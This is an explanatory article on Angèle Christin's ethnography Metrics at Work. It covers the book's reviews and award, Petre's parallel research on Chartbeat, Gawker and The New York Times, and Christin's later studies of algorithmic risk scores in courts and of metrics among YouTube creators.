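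Christin acknowledges the pressure. She and Petre discuss "impact metrics", which track results such as a change in the law after a story appears, and note that these have spread mainly in nonprofit newsrooms funded by foundations or universities. They take this as a sign that most audience metrics remain strongly tied to economic pressure. Her best reply is probably that interpretation determines who bears the pressure. At TheNotebook the editors dealt with it as part of their job, while at LaPlace the writers took it personally. That difference matters to the people concerned, but it is not the same as autonomy. Christin's evidence counts against the idea that software dictates how people work, but the advertising market may still have pushed both sites in the same direction.

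Møller Hartley ends her review by asking how the different readings of the metrics affected the news itself. Christin writes in her description of the book that they did affect the news produced in each country. If the two sites had ended up publishing the same kinds of article, the contrast would mostly be about newsroom morale.

The two sites published somewhat different material. LaPlace kept its unpopular sections and ran far more work by non-journalists than TheNotebook did. But LaPlace had invited these contributions from the beginning, before the race for traffic, so they are poor evidence for an effect of metrics. The home pages are better evidence. TheNotebook's editors separated the long, prestigious pieces from the quick ones and gave them the best positions, while LaPlace mixed reports, blog posts and readers' testimonies together. Learning whether the reporting differed as much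 as the layout would require comparing how the two sites covered the same events.

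## Reviews, award and later research

Reviews of *Metrics at Work* appeared in English, French and Russian, and most were favourable. The title of one, *Technology, Culture, and Social Control in the Newsroom Revisited* (2021), recalls "Social Control in the Newsroom", a 1955 article by the sociologist Warren Breed about how reporters learn to follow their paper's policy even though it is rarely explained to them. LaPlace's writers raise a similar question, because they watched their traffic without being told to.

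Reviewers agree most about the method. Zilberstein considers the comparison a strength and places the book in a line of work on the French and American press that goes back to Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America* (1835). She also recommends the appendix for its advice on doing ethnography when people work on screens. Møller Hartley finds the descriptions of newsroom life very convincing and calls the book essential for anyone who does ethnography in newsrooms.

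The comparison is also more credible because its result surprised Christin. In a 2021 interview for *Accounts*, the newsletter of the American Sociological Association's economic sociology section, she said she had expected digital technology to affect French newsrooms less than American ones, but she found the opposite. She evidently did not pick out scenes to fit her first idea, though an ethnographer with hundreds of hours of notes could easily do so.

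### What journalism scholars and sociologists took from it

Reviewers differed more over what the book was useful for. Koo (2021), in *Numbers That Matter in Journalism*, reviewed it together with a book about how reporters use statistics in their stories. Koo drew from both the ethical lesson that numbers should help journalists serve the public and should not become a goal in themselves. Koo also worries that readers will lose trust in news organisations that seem to care only about traffic. That worry is Koo's own, since Christin studied the people who make news rather than its readers.

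Koo also thinks journalists are obliged to use audience data to check whether their editorial choices inform people. By that standard, the writers at TheNotebook who left their traffic e-mails unread were neglecting part of their job, although in Christin's account their indifference protected their professional judgment. The Paris writers were at least asking the right question, but clicks were a poor way to answer it because they record whether somebody opened an article, not whether they learned anything from it.

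Sociologists of work were less interested in how journalists ought to behave. Stiglich points out that most research on data technologies in the workplace is about surveillance or automating what managers do. Christin also asked what the numbers mean to the workers. She calls the result "divergence within convergence", meaning that metrics came to structure web journalism on both sides of the Atlantic, but in different forms.

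The book also shifts attention for sociologists of quantification, who study how counting and measuring change what people do. Bastin contrasts it with the tradition of the French statistician and historian Alain Desrosières, which connects tools of measurement to the government of individuals. Christin says much less about who designed the numbers and why than about what happens once people receive them.

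Bastin also welcomes her choice of journalists as subjects. Much of the concern about algorithms is about companies or public agencies imposing them on people with little power. Journalists are highly educated and their profession gives them many ways to resist, but click counts affected even them.

The same choice limits how widely the argument applies. Stiglich opens his review with drivers whom customers rate after every trip. A driver may think the rating reflects the traffic or the passenger's mood, but that opinion is of little use if the company acts on the rating anyway. At TheNotebook, a writer could dismiss a click count because colleagues and editors also judged the work by other standards. Workers who have no other standard to appeal to can still dispute what a number means, but their interpretation is less likely to affect how they are judged.

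### Borrowed theories and old fieldwork

Christin draws on many theorists for a book of some 250 pages. Bogomazova lists Bourdieu on fields, Boltanski and Thévenot on worlds, and DiMaggio and Powell on isomorphism, and does not object to the mixture. Christin also uses Geertz, Foucault and Zelizer.

Møller Hartley thinks that Christin may have sacrificed theoretical depth for ethnographic detail. Christin uses Bourdieu's idea of the field to compare the two countries, but she analyses the newsrooms through "boundary work", a concept from the sociology of science for how professionals mark off what belongs to their job. Møller Hartley would have liked to see more of Bourdieu's idea in the newsroom analysis. She also asks whether metrics are changing the forms of "capital" in journalism, Bourdieu's term for the resources that give people standing in a field. For example, a writer with a large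 audience might now gain the respect of colleagues, or only a stronger position when asking for a raise.

This criticism seems right, and it matters most for LaPlace. Bourdieu's theory would trace the writers' anxiety to ambitions they had acquired as French journalists, while Foucault's would trace it to a workplace where everyone could see how everyone else was doing. A LaPlace writer who moved to TheNotebook should have stayed anxious under Bourdieu's explanation but become less anxious under Foucault's. Christin uses both theories without saying which explains more of the anxiety.

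Zilberstein notes a different omission, that Christin does not engage directly with the "social construction of technology", a school of research that Wiebe Bijker, Trevor Pinch and others founded in the 1980s and that also rejected technological determinism. Its best-known studies ask how groups with different interests settle on the design of a new device, such as the bicycle. The journalists Christin studied received a finished program and went on disagreeing about it, so she had something to add to that research. Saying so would have made it clearer what was new in her argument.

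Another weakness is that Christin finished her fieldwork in 2015, five years before the book came out. By then LaPlace had lost most of its journalists, and TheNotebook was earning money from podcasts and members as well as from advertising. A site with paying members needs to know whether readers value it enough to stay, and page views are a poor measure of that. Readers therefore learn little from the book about what analytics mean in a newsroom that depends on subscriptions.

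Christin has a general answer to such complaints. She told Park that studies of digital technology suffer from "generalized amnesia", because scholars rush to cover each new platform even though many of the changes they find have been under way for two centuries. Møller Hartley also thinks the struggle between commercial and editorial aims intensified in the 2010s rather than starting then. This is a good defence of the argument about determinism, because one well-documented case of the same tool having different effects is enough to support it, whatever the date. It is less convincing for the book's description of newsrooms, which is best read as a record of the early 2010s.

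### The Zelizer award

In 2022 the economic sociology section of the American Sociological Association gave *Metrics at Work* its Viviana Zelizer Best Book Award. The section's newsletter, *Accounts* (2022), lists Christin as co-winner with Rebecca Elliott, whose book *Underwater* is about flood insurance and climate change. Christin's article "Counting Clicks", from the same research, had already won the section's Granovetter Award for best article in 2019, according to the association's list of past winners.

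The award is named after Zelizer, who taught Christin at Princeton and whose work on money was the model for Christin's treatment of clicks. Christin said in the 2021 interview that she kept thinking, as she wrote, that algorithms "were not that different from money". The economic sociologists who gave the award knew Zelizer's argument well, which may help explain why they honoured its extension to web traffic.

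### Petre on Chartbeat, Gawker and *The New York Times*

Caitlin Petre, Christin's co-author on "Making Peace with Metrics", studied the same software at about the same time. Her report for the Tow Center at Columbia University, *The Traffic Factories* (2015), used case studies of Chartbeat itself, the blog network Gawker Media and *The New York Times*. She developed the research into a book, *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021).

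Her time at Chartbeat filled a gap in Christin's study, which, as Bastin remarks, hardly covers the design of the algorithms. Developers of analytics software had told Christin that they cared about quality journalism and wanted to help writers reach an audience. She then saw newsrooms use such programs to produce clickbait headlines and slideshows, and concluded that users had changed the tool's purpose. In the 2021 interview, she called for more research on the "architects" of digital systems.

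Petre's view of the architects is less charitable. In her account, Chartbeat's dashboard borrows features such as instant feedback and constantly changing scores from addictive games, and journalists who get hooked on it push themselves to work harder. She regards metrics as a new form of managerial surveillance and discipline. But she doesn't think management always wins, because some journalists use good numbers to argue for their own worth and independence.

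Christin and Petre therefore interpret the same behaviour differently. LaPlace's writers watched Chartbeat although their editors had not asked them to. For Christin, this shows that the numbers meant something to them as French journalists. On Petre's account, such voluntary effort is how the control works. Managers do not have to demand more traffic from writers who already want a higher score, and the owners benefit from the traffic whether or not anyone demanded it.

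Petre's explanation does not easily account for TheNotebook, whose writers had access to the same game but mostly didn't play it. A purely cultural explanation is also hard to reconcile with LaPlace, because a civic sense of duty does not explain why people would check a counter many times an hour. The two explanations are fairly compatible if the dashboard's design explains why it is hard to stop watching and the newsroom's culture explains who starts watching it.

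Petre's two newsrooms also allow a comparison that Christin's main pair could not, between very different organisations in the same country using the same tool, Chartbeat. A *Book Review* (2023) in *Qualitative Sociology Review* explains that Petre chose the *Times* for its prestige and professionalism, and Gawker as a contrast, because its bloggers enjoyed breaking the rules of traditional journalism. Gawker focused intently on traffic and displayed rankings where its staff could see them, while the *Times* let editors, but not most reporters, see the data.

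This supports Christin's claim that the software does not fix its own effects, but it fits poorly with her explanation by national tradition. Gawker's writers worked in New York and cared about their numbers despite the long-standing American separation between journalism and business. They resembled the staff of LaPlace more than the staff of TheNotebook. Gawker was on the margins of American journalism, and LaPlace's founders came from the margins of the French press, so a publication's standing may matter as much as its country. Four newsrooms are too few to settle this, but Ben-Menachem's interviews with American crime reporters also suggest that standing matters, because the reporters who could disregard a weak figure were those with a strong record.

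Even at Gawker, writers felt shame about chasing traffic. Petre (2022), in *"Traffic whoring" or simply optimizing?*, describes an experiment that A. J. Daulerio, the editor of Gawker.com, announced in January 2012. Each day a different writer would post whatever was likely to draw the most visitors, so that the others could work on more substantial stories. This was a small version of TheNotebook's division between fast and slow news, except that the writers took turns.

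Petre argues that journalists distinguish "clean" from "dirty" metrics so that they can use the numbers and still think of themselves as professionals. The insult in her title, used at Gawker, had a parallel in France. Christin reports that French journalists also compared the pursuit of clicks to prostitution, even as they talked about their traffic all day. Journalists in the two countries seem to have condemned clicks in the same terms, despite their other differences.

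### From newsrooms to courts

Christin had taken her argument beyond journalism before the book appeared. According to Stanford News, she began gathering information in 2015 on four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France, and had interviewed judges, defence lawyers, probation officers and others by the time she published *Algorithms in practice* in 2017.

Many American courts use risk-assessment tools. These programs use a defendant's criminal history, social background and other variables to estimate how likely the person is to commit another crime or miss a court date while on bail. Supporters hope the tools will reduce racial bias and jail overcrowding by identifying people judges can safely release.

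Christin found that many judges and prosecutors did not use the scores. Some distrusted them because private companies had built the tools and kept the code secret. A former prosecutor told her, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors," and added that the output was only as good as the input data, and that this data was controversial. Managers in both courts and newsrooms described their organisations as modern and data-driven, while many of the professionals under them worked much as before.

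The book describes how two newsrooms reacted differently to the same program, while the paper finds similar reactions in two professions that used different programs. These findings are compatible. Professionals used to exercising their own judgment may defend it in similar ways anywhere, but whether they feel threatened by metrics depends on where they work.

The comparison between newsrooms and courts has limits. A click count measures the writer's work, so a writer can take it as a judgment of their talent, whereas a risk score assesses the defendant rather than the judge. Ignoring the number also affects different people. A writer who never opens the dashboard may lose the site some advertising money. A judge who disregards a reliable low-risk score may keep someone in jail who could have gone home, while one who disregards a biased high-risk score may prevent an injustice. A gap between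 a tool's intended and actual use is therefore neither good nor bad in itself.

Judges also have more authority than journalists, so the courts do not show what happens to workers who cannot refuse. Research on the police comes a little closer. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Christin and the sociologist Sarah Brayne compared a police department with a criminal court. Staff in both places feared that predictive software would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. They responded by dragging their feet and obscuring the data that the systems relied on. Fear of surveillance was a main reason for their resistance, whereas *Metrics at Work* treats it as only part of the explanation.

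According to Stanford University, Christin's most recent project is about influencers on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, and her publications include a 2021 article on metrics and status among YouTube creators who comment on other creators' quarrels. Only a newsroom's staff can see its dashboard, but a YouTube video usually shows its view count to everyone who watches it, including the creator's rivals, so a creator cannot avoid the figure by leaving an email unread.
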